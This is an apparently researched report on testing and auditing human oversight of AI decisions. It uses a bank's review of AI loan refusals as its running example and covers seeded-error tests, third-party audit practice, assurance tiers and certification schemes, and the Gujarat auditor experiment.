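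Doctors given unchanged advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All 44 doctors would have met a checklist item on AI training. The trial measured how much bad advice harmed the doctors' reasoning, not whether they detected the errors, since a doctor could reach the right diagnosis without opening the recommendation. Errors were also far more common than they should be in practice, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

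A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. Again, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other types of language model. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw neither (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

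The bank could compare two review screens in the same way. The test should include some errors that the traffic light wrongly marks green, because officers might shift their trust from the scoring software to the light.

### The "Keeping an Eye on AI" template

A hit rate does not explain why officers missed errors. The 2026 framework from Gaube and colleagues can help, because it includes a template for documenting how oversight is supposed to work. The template has sections for:

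- the task, the AI system, the people who use it and their organisation
- the purpose of oversight, and its tools, staff and organisation
- how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene

The framework also treats monitoring as signal detection, in which the relevant information must be available and overseers must notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they also need the skill, authority and practical means to act.

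The bank could use these conditions to sort the errors its officers missed. If officers missed the second income because the payslip was not in the file they could open, more training would not help. If they saw it but assumed the software had counted it, training might help. If they noticed the mistake but gave up because a manager had to approve every reversal, the bank should change the approval rule.

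Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, software assigns scores to recorded job interviews, and poor sound can lower the scores, especially for applicants whose first language is not English. By completing the template, they identified a risk that two designated overseers would each leave this problem to the other.

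Small teams of the paper's own co-authors, chosen for their knowledge of each field, completed the templates. This tested whether experts could use the template and whether it helped them think through the oversight arrangements. It did not measure whether overseers catch errors or whether organisations that use the template have better oversight. For the hiring case, a researcher could test whether overseers catch errors by planting interviews with faulty transcripts and counting how many the hiring managers noticed.

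### Test awareness and workload

People who suspect a test may check more carefully than usual. In the programming study, participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first three tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed 51 per cent in the next round. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement.

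Such alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. Still, a bank that tests its officers on one announced day will probably overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

The tester can reduce this problem by planting errors throughout the year and giving each officer different ones, so that colleagues cannot warn each other. The tester can also compare review times. If officers spend four minutes on planted cases and ninety seconds on ordinary ones, they have probably learned to recognise the planted cases.

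Workload affects the result too. An officer who has half an hour per file may catch nearly every error, but miss most of them when working through forty files in a morning. The bank's claim is about ordinary work, so the bank should test officers at their normal caseload and publish that caseload with the results.

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair itself, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors. The ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough time. If hit rates fall as caseloads rise, the bank should review its staffing before blaming the officers.

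### Telling staff about the test

Dissanayake and colleagues obtained their participants' informed consent. Consent is harder to rely on at work because an employee may feel unable to refuse, so European data-protection law treats it cautiously. The bank will probably need another legal basis for recording the results and may have to consult staff representatives.

The bank can still tell officers that it plants errors all year, what it records and who sees the results. This won't spoil the test as long as officers don't know which cases are planted. It might also make them more careful with every file, which would be good for applicants.

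The results are a poor basis for judging individual officers. If five officers share 50 planted errors equally, each sees ten, and an officer who catches seven has a 95 per cent confidence interval for their detection rate of roughly 40 to 89 per cent, which is too wide for a fair ranking. Officers who fear for their jobs may also start overturning correct refusals to be safe. The bank could report results only for the team. If an officer misses nearly all of the planted errors, it could plant more for that officer before drawing a conclusion. The ICO recommends having a process to re-review decisions if a reviewer turns out to be unreliable.

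### Retesting after a change

Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat empirical tests, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. An update can make an old result obsolete even if the officers and the total number of errors stay the same. Suppose 80 per cent of the new version's wrong refusals leave out a second income, and the other two types make up 10 per cent each. With the hit rates in the table, the officers would catch

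0.8 × 40% + 0.1 × 94% + 0.1 × 86% = 50%

of the errors, down from 70 per cent in the test.

The bank should therefore retest when the supplier releases a version that makes different kinds of errors, and after redesigning the review screen, raising caseloads or replacing many officers. A dozen planted errors may reveal a collapse in the share that officers catch, but not a moderate decline. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, the bank would need about 350 planted errors before the change and 350 after it.

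### Who should run the test

The lending department should not choose the errors, because it benefits from easy ones and its managers could warn the officers. The software supplier knows where its product fails, but may want to leave out the most embarrassing examples. Internal auditors are better placed because they can plant errors throughout the year, but they still work for the bank.

An outside tester could choose the errors and calculate the results while internal audit places the cases in the queue. A lending specialist would first confirm which planted refusals are wrong, so that nobody can dispute the answers afterwards. The tester should also fix the number of errors and the pass mark in advance. The ICO already expects a written plan for testing an AI system's outputs, including the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

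Whoever places the cases needs permission to add applications to the live queue and change what the software displays. Someone with that access could also tamper with a real application, so the bank should log every insertion and require a second person to approve it.

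## How third-party audits work and where they fail

In a third-party audit, an outside body cross-checks the records and may plant errors, so an insurer can use its conclusion without opening a loan file. How far the insurer should trust that conclusion depends on what the auditor examined and who chose and paid the auditor. In an Indian experiment on pollution audits, auditors hired by the factories they audited falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit.

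### From the engagement to the fieldwork

Auditors have no settled procedure for auditing human oversight, so they must adapt general audit practice. Suppose the bank hires an audit firm in January 2027 to examine its 40,000 consumer loan refusals from 2026.

The bank and the auditor first agree on the criteria. They adopt the more precise version of the bank's claim, that a loan officer recorded a decision on every refusal before the letter went out. The engagement letter sets out this claim, the level of assurance, what counts as an exception and who will receive the report. It should also state whether the auditor will test how well officers catch errors, or only whether they recorded their decisions.

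The bank has an interest in easy criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should be free to define their own measures instead of just confirming the company's choices. Their proposals concern developers of the most capable AI systems, but a bank could also bias an audit through its own choices, for example by offering only its mortgage desk for inspection.

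The auditor then asks for the review log, the mailing system's records, the staff rotas and a test account on the review software. It also needs to choose the cases and interviewees itself. Because loan files contain personal data, the auditor might read them only at the bank's offices, one of the protections Brundage and colleagues suggest for sensitive material. They would also have the auditor treat an unjustified refusal to hand over the mailing records as evidence against the bank, which is called an adverse inference. Accountants who cannot get the evidence they need qualify their conclusion or decline to give one.

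The auditor next interviews the head of lending, the people who maintain the software and several loan officers, each without a manager in the room. It might ask officers what they do when they disagree with the score, and when they last reversed a refusal. If the head of lending says that officers can reverse any refusal, but three of five officers say they need a manager's approval, the auditor has found a restriction that may not appear in the written policy or the log. Interviews are weak evidence on their own, because staff forget things and may have rehearsed their answers, but they help the auditor decide what to test.

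In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one case from beginning to end. For application 102, it would watch L. Meyer reopen the file, see what was on the screen, and trace the decision through to the letter that left at 16:02. At each step, it would ask who could change the record and what happens if the step fails. It would learn that the mailing system sends every letter in its queue at 16:00, including letters for cases that no officer has finished reviewing. The auditor could not tell from this one case how often that happens.

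To find out, the auditor repeats the check itself, a procedure called reperformance. It draws 300 refusal letters at random from the mailing records and looks for a decision that predates each one. A lending specialist also reworks 60 of the files without seeing the officers' answers. This goes further than recomputing a score, because the specialist returns to the payslips instead of relying on the recorded inputs. If the engagement covers detection, the auditor adds seeded errors.

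### From the findings to the report

A useful audit finding describes the requirement, the evidence, the cause and the consequence. Suppose three of the 300 letters went out before any officer had recorded a decision, and the cause was the 16:00 release. An auditor who knows the cause can search the whole year for the same fault, and in this example finds 270 letters.

The bank then gets a chance to reply, and produces paper forms for 20 of the 270 cases, which officers reviewed by hand during a software outage. The auditor accepts the forms because the bank's scanning archive recorded them before the letters went out, and reduces the number of exceptions to 250. The bank also argues that 250 out of 40,000 is too few to matter. The auditor rejects this because the bank used the word "every" in its claim and both sides agreed in advance what counted as an exception.

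Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusion. To do this, the auditor could send its factual findings to the bank before drafting the conclusion, keep every draft, and print the bank's reply in the report. A reader could then see which findings changed and why.

The conclusion takes one of four forms. An auditor who finds the claim fairly stated gives an unmodified conclusion. A qualified conclusion accepts the claim except for a specified problem, and an adverse conclusion rejects it. If the auditor lacks enough evidence to judge, it gives a disclaimer, which is not a finding in the bank's favour. With 250 exceptions, the bank would receive an adverse conclusion:

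> In our opinion, the bank's statement is not fairly stated, because 250 refusal letters left before a loan officer had recorded a decision.

The rate was 99.4 per cent, so the same evidence would have supported a claim of "at least 99 per cent", provided the search found every late decision.

The report also needs validity conditions, which define when readers can keep relying on it. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit conclusion lapse automatically when an assumption behind it no longer holds. For the bank, the auditor might specify version 4.2 of the model, the current review screen and a maximum of 40 files per officer per day. If the supplier installs version 5 in March 2027, the report still describes 2026 accurately, but the insurer should stop treating it as evidence about current reviews.

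Different parts of the bank's oversight change at different speeds. An annual audit may be enough for its staffing policy, while a new model version should trigger a fresh review. Software could monitor the backlog daily. Brundage and colleagues concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change requires an auditor to return.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tried out a framework, with ready-made materials, for assessing many kinds of AI systems. They call this "assurance" because they associate audits with looking for faults after the event, and they want assessors to return throughout a system's life and help improve it.

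The first of the framework's four parts is a responsibility matrix. This grid lists six groups down the side (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) and the stages of an AI system's life across the top, from the decision to build it to monitoring in use. Each cell records how much responsibility one group has at one stage. At the bank, the loan officers are end-users and the applicants are an affected community. Filling in the grid might reveal that the bank and its supplier each expect the other to watch for drift in the model.

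The assessor's interview protocol has general questions for everyone and further questions for each role. Leaders say who monitors the system and what would make them shut it down. Deployers explain how they would know when to return to an earlier version, and end-users describe how they turn the system's output into a decision.

Assessors grade each of the 41 subcategories in a maturity matrix twice, once for the process followed and once for the outcome, as Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The subcategory closest to human oversight covers the response to harm. A team whose plans don't include switching the model off would get Basic for process. To reach Intermediate, it must have considered switching off, rolling back or overriding the model in the most serious and likely situations. For the outcome, an untested rollback procedure may earn only Basic.

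None of the 41 subcategories is specifically about human oversight, and the row on harm sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The bank's officers could miss most wrong refusals even if the bank had a well-rehearsed plan for switching off its scoring software.

The last part is a report template. It lists the people interviewed and the documents examined, recommends improvements, and gives one of four ratings for each stage and for the system as a whole:

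| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor did not get enough access |
| 2 | Enough access, but the system falls below baseline expectations |
| 3 | The system meets the baseline but not best practice |
| 4 | The system meets best practice |

The lowest stage rating becomes the overall rating. If the assessor has full access, a single Lagging grade anywhere limits the whole system to a 2. This means an operator cannot offset a weakness with good grades elsewhere, or improve its rating by withholding documents. But a bank with excellent reviewers and poor records of how it chose its data could get the same 2 as a bank with no working oversight.

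Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two AI systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they interviewed seven people, including three end-users. Each interview lasted one to two hours. The researchers also briefly presented the framework to six experts and asked for their opinions.

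The interviews revealed real problems. A designer of the document tool described "building something that no one was asking for", and a leader said the business had pushed for it to show activity in AI. At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had also left gaps in both organisations' institutional memory, which is a good reason to audit early.

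The two trials are thin evidence that the framework would work for human oversight. The firm had already retired the document tool, and the housing model was still in testing, so the researchers could not observe people overseeing either system in regular use. They collected no data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews far more than the grading of outcomes. The first case also helped shape the matrix, so only the second was a fresh trial of it. Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies that compare teams with and without the framework.

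They also define "third party" loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, this definition includes the bank's own internal auditors, whom ISO/IEC 17000 would class as first-party. An insurer who receives a report in this format should therefore check who employed the assessor. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the research.

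### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the example, the bank chose the audit firm, pays its fee and will decide whether to hire it again. A firm that wants to be rehired has a reason to accept the 20 paper forms without checking the scanning archive. The EU AI Act does not remove this problem, because a provider that needs a notified body can usually choose which one.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result, but they consider this rule insufficient because the auditor may still expect favourable findings to bring more work. They urge the field to research other ways of paying auditors and to make progress by the end of 2026. For example, a regulator could collect a levy from all banks and assign the auditors itself.

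They also propose limits on auditors' other ties to the company. An audit firm should not depend on one client for a large share of its income. Other professions often set the limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees, though that may be too strict for a field with few clients. The firm should also keep consulting separate from auditing. If it had designed the bank's review procedure, it would be judging its own work, and an adverse conclusion would embarrass the colleagues who sold the design.

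Cooling-off periods are waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor. The bank's former head of lending should not lead its audit a few months after leaving, and an auditor should not be able to move straight into a senior job at the bank. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period in both directions, with some exceptions because experts are so scarce. A recent employee could join the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, as long as someone else leads it. The lead auditor should hold no direct financial stake in the company, and other team members should disclose any they hold.

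Standard contracts would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Companies and AI assessors now usually negotiate their own confidential terms, and sometimes do not disclose who carried out an assessment. If every contract gave the auditor the same access and right to report, a company could not choose an auditor for requesting less access or weaker reporting rights.

These are proposals, and several of the people proposing them work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing. The best test of such safeguards comes from pollution control.

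### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

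The audit market was nevertheless working badly. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 at random to the new system, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

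1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

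Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the control group. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with someone else's measurements at the same place soon afterwards. The percentages below follow from their regression estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | about 85% | about 67% |
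| According to the back-check | about 56% | about 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors tended to report values just below the limit. They reported particulate air pollution above the limit at only 7 per cent of control factories, compared with 59 per cent in the back-checks. They placed 73 per cent of the factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, although only 19 per cent belonged there.

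Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The result therefore cannot be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories in the treatment group also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution again in both groups, leaving out factories that were also part of a separate experiment on inspections. In standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, the control group averaged 0.08 above the average back-check and the treatment group about 0.14 below it, a difference of 0.21. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

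The share of readings within the legal limit was 57 per cent in the control group and about 3 points higher in the treatment group, a difference that could be due to chance. Accurate audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped in the treatment group when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered. The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

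A similar system for human oversight would also need a second measurement. A back-checker could draw its own sample of the bank's refusal letters or plant its own errors, then compare its results with the auditor's. It should not rely on rereading the review log, because both would miss any cases omitted from the log, and a bonus for agreement would reward the auditor for missing them.

Someone must also have the power to assign auditors. In Gujarat the regulator took part from the start and approved the changes, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief by 3ie, which helped pay for the study. An insurer has no such power over the bank, but it could name three acceptable audit firms in its contract and pick one each year.

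### Accreditation and ISO certificates

Gujarat's auditors held official certification and still filed false reports, so a credential is limited evidence of honest work. It can show that an auditor has the right training and procedures, but someone has to examine finished audits to learn whether the auditor follows them.

In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal, inspects audits of public companies and can punish the firms that carried them out. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, which could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. They also propose an accreditation programme with several grades and specialities. A speciality in human oversight would make sense, because an expert in model security may know little about testing loan officers'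 oversight of AI.

Management system audits already have an accreditation structure. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. Certification bodies, not ISO, audit and certify organisations against the standard, and national accreditation bodies assess the certification bodies.

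ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including what their auditors need to know about AI. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. It applies to certifiers, so the bank itself cannot be certified against it. Certifiers can legally sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited, so the insurer should check with the accreditation body that the certifier's accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42006.

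A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year. The auditors check that the bank has the required processes and use sampling to check that it follows them. That gives the insurer some reason to believe that somebody at the bank is responsible for oversight and that the bank looks for its own failures.

A certification audit leaves much of what the insurer wants to know unexamined. The bank defines the scope of its management system and might leave out the scoring software. It also lists which of the standard's controls it applies and justifies any it omits. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 mentions human reviewers with authority to override an AI system, but the standard sets no minimum review time, maximum caseload or required detection rate. The auditor may look at a few reviews without matching a year's refusals to the letters or planting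 any errors. The bank could therefore hold a valid certificate even if 250 letters a year went out before anyone had made a decision.

### The accusations against Delve

Certification can fail more completely if nobody does the work behind a certificate. In March 2026 an anonymous author alleged that Delve, an American start-up that used AI to help companies obtain compliance reports, had faked its customers' compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises the accusations as producing identical audit reports, fabricating evidence of security controls and passing certifications to unaccredited firms overseas.

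Delve disputes this. According to Inc., it attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quotes co-founder Kaushik saying that the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Inc. also reported that several customers had announced a move to competitors. Delve also left the start-up programme Y Combinator, and its other founder, Kocalar, described the departure as "parting ways".

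These remain allegations, and they concern security and privacy, not human oversight, but they suggest some inexpensive checks for anyone relying on an audit. The insurer could confirm with the audit firm that it issued the report, ask which of the bank's records the auditor opened, and compare the report with one the firm wrote for another client. Shared wording about the procedure is normal, but identical exceptions or test results would need an explanation.

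### Whether audits should be compulsory

NTIA has recommended mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems. Opponents can object to the cost. The practitioners Kim and colleagues interviewed worried about the time and money an assessment takes, and suggested reserving it for high-risk uses or replacing some interviews with emails. Emails would be cheaper, but a manager could help write the answers. The cost would burden small lenders most, because an auditor has to understand a lender's software and procedures whether it refuses 500 applicants or 40,000. A regulator could exempt small lenders or let several that use the same software share part of an audit.

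Supporters reply that the harm an audit prevents may cost more than the audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive, and nobody has a comparable estimate for human oversight. There is also little sign that companies will volunteer for audits. Kim and colleagues heard from one lawyer at a large car company who could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The lawyer said that internal teams often know the business and the system better.

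A second objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. If a law required thousands of audits next year, operators would hire whoever was available, and the weakest firms might grow fastest. Brundage and colleagues accept that expertise is scarce and suggest that specialist firms work together under a lead auditor who is responsible for the whole audit. The shortage may be less severe for audits of a bank's review desk than for audits of the most advanced AI models. Accountants can already match records, and experienced lenders can rework loan files. Fewer people can design a sound seeded-error test, so a regulator could phase in that requirement later.

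Companies also object that auditors would see confidential information, including personal data and details of their software, although they already show such material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The summary should still contain the scope, the procedures, the number of exceptions and the conclusion. Otherwise, a bank could leave out the 250 late decisions as commercially sensitive and make an adverse report look favourable.

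The hardest objection to answer is that mandatory audits can give false comfort. Gujarat had required audits since 1996, which created a market of factories that needed a report but did not want an accurate one. Auditors competed on price and leniency. Even though closure was a possible penalty, about three in ten factories in the study filed no audit in a given year, some because they believed the rule did not apply to them. A badly designed audit requirement could likewise give thousands of banks a certificate that misleads insurers more than having no certificate would. Kim and colleagues also worry about such performative compliance, and suggest studying whether publishing the reports regularly would discourage it.

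The best reply comes from the same experiment. False reports fell by about 80 per cent after changes to who assigned, paid and checked the auditors, while the factories' legal duty stayed the same. A regulator that can make those changes has a reasonable case for compulsory audits of high-risk uses. If it cannot, it might learn more by thoroughly examining the reviews of a few randomly chosen banks itself each year than by requiring every bank to buy its own audit.

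## Assurance tiers and how organisations move between them

Assurance tiers are meant to help relying parties, such as a regulator that examines only a few banks each year, compare claims they haven't checked themselves. Each tier is a named level that shows how strongly someone has checked a claim, from a questionnaire at the bottom to continuous outside inspection at the top. The names are easy to misread because Level 1 can mean either that nobody outside the operator has checked anything or that outside testers have spent several weeks with the system.

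### Four ladders for AI

OVERT is an open standard for records that show which controls ran when an AI system handled a request. Glacis wrote the initial draft and sells a product that uses OVERT as its record format, according to its paper *An open receipt format for runtime assurance proof* (2026). Glacis' *The OVERT conformance ladder for AI conformity assessment* sets out four levels. At level 1, the operator only declares its controls. At level 2, the controls must run on live requests, for example by blocking any tool the AI has no permission to use. Level 3 adds a signed receipt for every decision, chained to the one before, but the operator still controls the notary, the service that signs the receipts. At level 4, someone else runs the notary and an independent assessor verifies the claim.

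Brundage and colleagues propose four "AVERI levels", named after the institute where Brundage works, for audits of companies that build the most capable AI. Even at level 1, an outside organisation does the audit, usually by testing one system for a few weeks. A level 2 audit takes months and covers internal documents, logs and staff interviews. At level 3, auditors stay for several years and may examine any part of the company. Level 4 adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections to catch deliberate deception by a company with a lot of money to spend on it.

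The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, extended its public STAR register to AI services as STAR for AI. A company enters at level 1 by answering a questionnaire about itself. Level 2 also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so an outside certifier must have audited the company's management system.

Hillier's proposal for Certisyn has three levels, called Documented, Operational and Adversarial-ready. An outside issuing partner co-issues the record at all three.

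| Level | Evidence | Independence | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT level 1 | The operator's declaration | None | None stated |
| OVERT level 2 | Controls running on live requests | None | None stated |
| OVERT level 3 | Signed, chained receipts | Operator controls the notary | None stated |
| OVERT level 4 | Signed, chained receipts | Outside notary and assessor | None stated |
| AVERI level 1 | Tests of one system, plus company statements | Outside evaluator | Weeks to a few months |
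| AVERI level 2 | Tests, logs, internal documents, interviews | Accredited outside auditor | Months |
| AVERI level 3 | Full access to systems, staff and decisions | Several auditors, whom the company does not pay | Several years |
| AVERI level 4 | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Several audit teams, probably with government involvement | Continuous |
| STAR for AI level 1 | Questionnaire | None | One point in time |
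| STAR for AI level 2 | Questionnaire and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Outside certifier | Three-year certificate with yearly checks |
| Certisyn Documented | Written policies, an inventory, a named owner | Outside issuing partner | At least 3 months |
| Certisyn Operational | Records of controls in use, reviews and exceptions | Outside issuing partner | At least 6 months |
| Certisyn Adversarial-ready | Evidence that controls withstand attacks and failures | Outside issuing partner | At least 12 months |

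An insurer cannot convert a level in one scheme into a level in another. OVERT mainly grades records and who controls them, AVERI grades the depth of an audit, and Certisyn bases much of its grade on the length of the track record. A bank could have OVERT level 3 receipts for every loan score without an auditor ever being involved. OVERT and AVERI also use the same abbreviation, "AAL", for their levels, so an insurer who sees "AAL-1" in a bank's brochure has to ask which scheme the bank means.

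OVERT's published materials are inconsistent about self-attestation. Glacis describes OVERT level 1 as useful for internal alignment, though nobody can check it independently. But the standard's website, *Observable Verification Evidence for Runtime Trust* (2026), says "Self‑attestation is not compliant" on the same page that lists all four levels. It also requires the attester to be structurally independent of the operator. Read strictly, this requirement would also exclude OVERT level 3, where Glacis places its own product today. An insurer would be safest treating only OVERT level 4 as external assurance.

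Even an OVERT level 4 receipt may contain little about human oversight. Glacis publishes a specimen receipt from a tool that drafts clinical notes. The receipt contains hashes of the input and output and records that the software evaluated 14 rules and allowed the action, but it has no field for a human reviewer. The standard has a separate section on attesting human involvement with AI agents, which may fill this gap. A bank would still have to show that its own receipts include the loan officer's decision.

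Certisyn assigns a level to each of eight governance areas, and the lowest normally becomes the overall level. A bank with seven areas at Operational and one at Documented would be rated Documented overall. Hillier's draft applies this rule "unless otherwise asserted" and does not explain when an exception is justified, so an insurer should read all eight levels.

### What the AVERI levels cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that auditing a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AVERI level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. An audit of one bank's review desk should cost much less, because the auditor would mostly match records and rework loan files.

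A higher level protects against failures that a lower one would miss. At AVERI level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They can spot a glaring gap between a policy and its documentation, but not intentional concealment. At level 2, they can find sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. They are likely to catch concealment only at level 3.

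An auditor working at the depth of AVERI level 1 would probably accept the bank's review log as complete, so an audit at that depth would not be worth paying for to support a claim about "every" refusal. An auditor working at the depth of level 2 would trace a sample of refusals through the bank's other records, and one at level 3 would have standing access to the mailing system.

When Brundage and colleagues published the levels in January 2026, they thought only AVERI level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected AVERI level 2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought the two highest levels might follow during 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommend AVERI level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI developers, and want the few leading companies to reach AVERI level 2 soon.

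### The US defence scheme

None of these tiered AI schemes has much of a track record. The fullest working example comes from US defence contracting, where the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) grades how well contractors protect government information. CMMC does not cover human oversight, but it has nearly every part that a tiered oversight scheme would need. Contractors also have money at stake, because the Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, can deny contracts to companies without the required CMMC status.

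The levels appear in the programme's regulation, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

| Status | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (Self) | 15 | The contractor | Every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | 110 | The contractor | Every three years |
| Level 2 (C3PAO) | The same 110 | An outside assessment firm | Every three years |
| Level 3 (DIBCAC) | 24 more | A government assessment centre | Every three years |

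Only the suffix shows who did the assessment. A supplier that advertises "CMMC Level 2" may have assessed itself, and a customer who overlooks the suffix could easily assume that a third party did the assessment.

A Level 2 assessment starts from 110 points and subtracts a weight *w* for each unmet requirement:

score = 110 − Σ*w*

An organisation loses five points for a gap that could let an attacker seriously exploit the network, three for a gap with a specific and confined effect, and one for most others. Scores start at 110 and the weights add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

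A contractor with small gaps can get a conditional status if it scores at least 88 points, which is 80 per cent of the maximum, and has a written plan to fix the gaps. Every gap in the plan must be worth only one point, except for encryption that works but lacks federal validation. The regulation also excludes some one-point requirements from the plan.

| Unmet requirements | Score | Share of 110 | Status |
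|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 100% | Final |
| Ten worth one point each, all eligible for repair | 100 | 91% | Conditional |
| One worth five points | 105 | 95% | None |
| Twenty-three worth one point each | 87 | 79% | None |

The contractor with 105 points fails even though it scores higher than the one with 100. This design is sensible for human oversight too. A bank with an outdated escalation guide could hold a conditional tier while it rewrites the guide, but a bank whose officers cannot reverse a refusal should have no tier, however good its paperwork is.

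The contractor then has 180 days to repair the gaps and pass a second assessment of them. During that time, the contract rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, lets the contractor rely on its conditional status. A self-assessed contractor checks its own repairs, while a contractor at Level 2 (C3PAO) needs an assessment firm to check them. If the contractor misses the deadline, the conditional status expires and it cannot win further contracts that require that status.

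A senior official must affirm compliance after every assessment and again each year. According to the Department of War, a Level 2 self-assessment lapses if the contractor misses the annual affirmation. Contractors must also keep their evidence for six years. Those that use an outside assessor must hash the files and hand over the hashes, which makes it hard to alter the evidence later. The government can carry out its own assessment at any time, and its result overrides the existing status.

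### A false score of 104

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million in a case that involved a false self-assessment. The case began before CMMC, when contractors already had to report their own scores. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the real score was −142. The company corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

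MORSECORP admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. A whistleblower started the case and received $851,000. The law firm Crowell's note *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the Act based on a failure to update a self-assessed score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

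The department did not notice anything wrong with the score, since 104 is an ordinary result for a careful company. A false claim to a human oversight tier would probably look just as ordinary, and whistleblowers might again be the most likely to expose it. If a loan officer knows that nobody reads the files, a reward like the one in this case gives them a reason to come forward.

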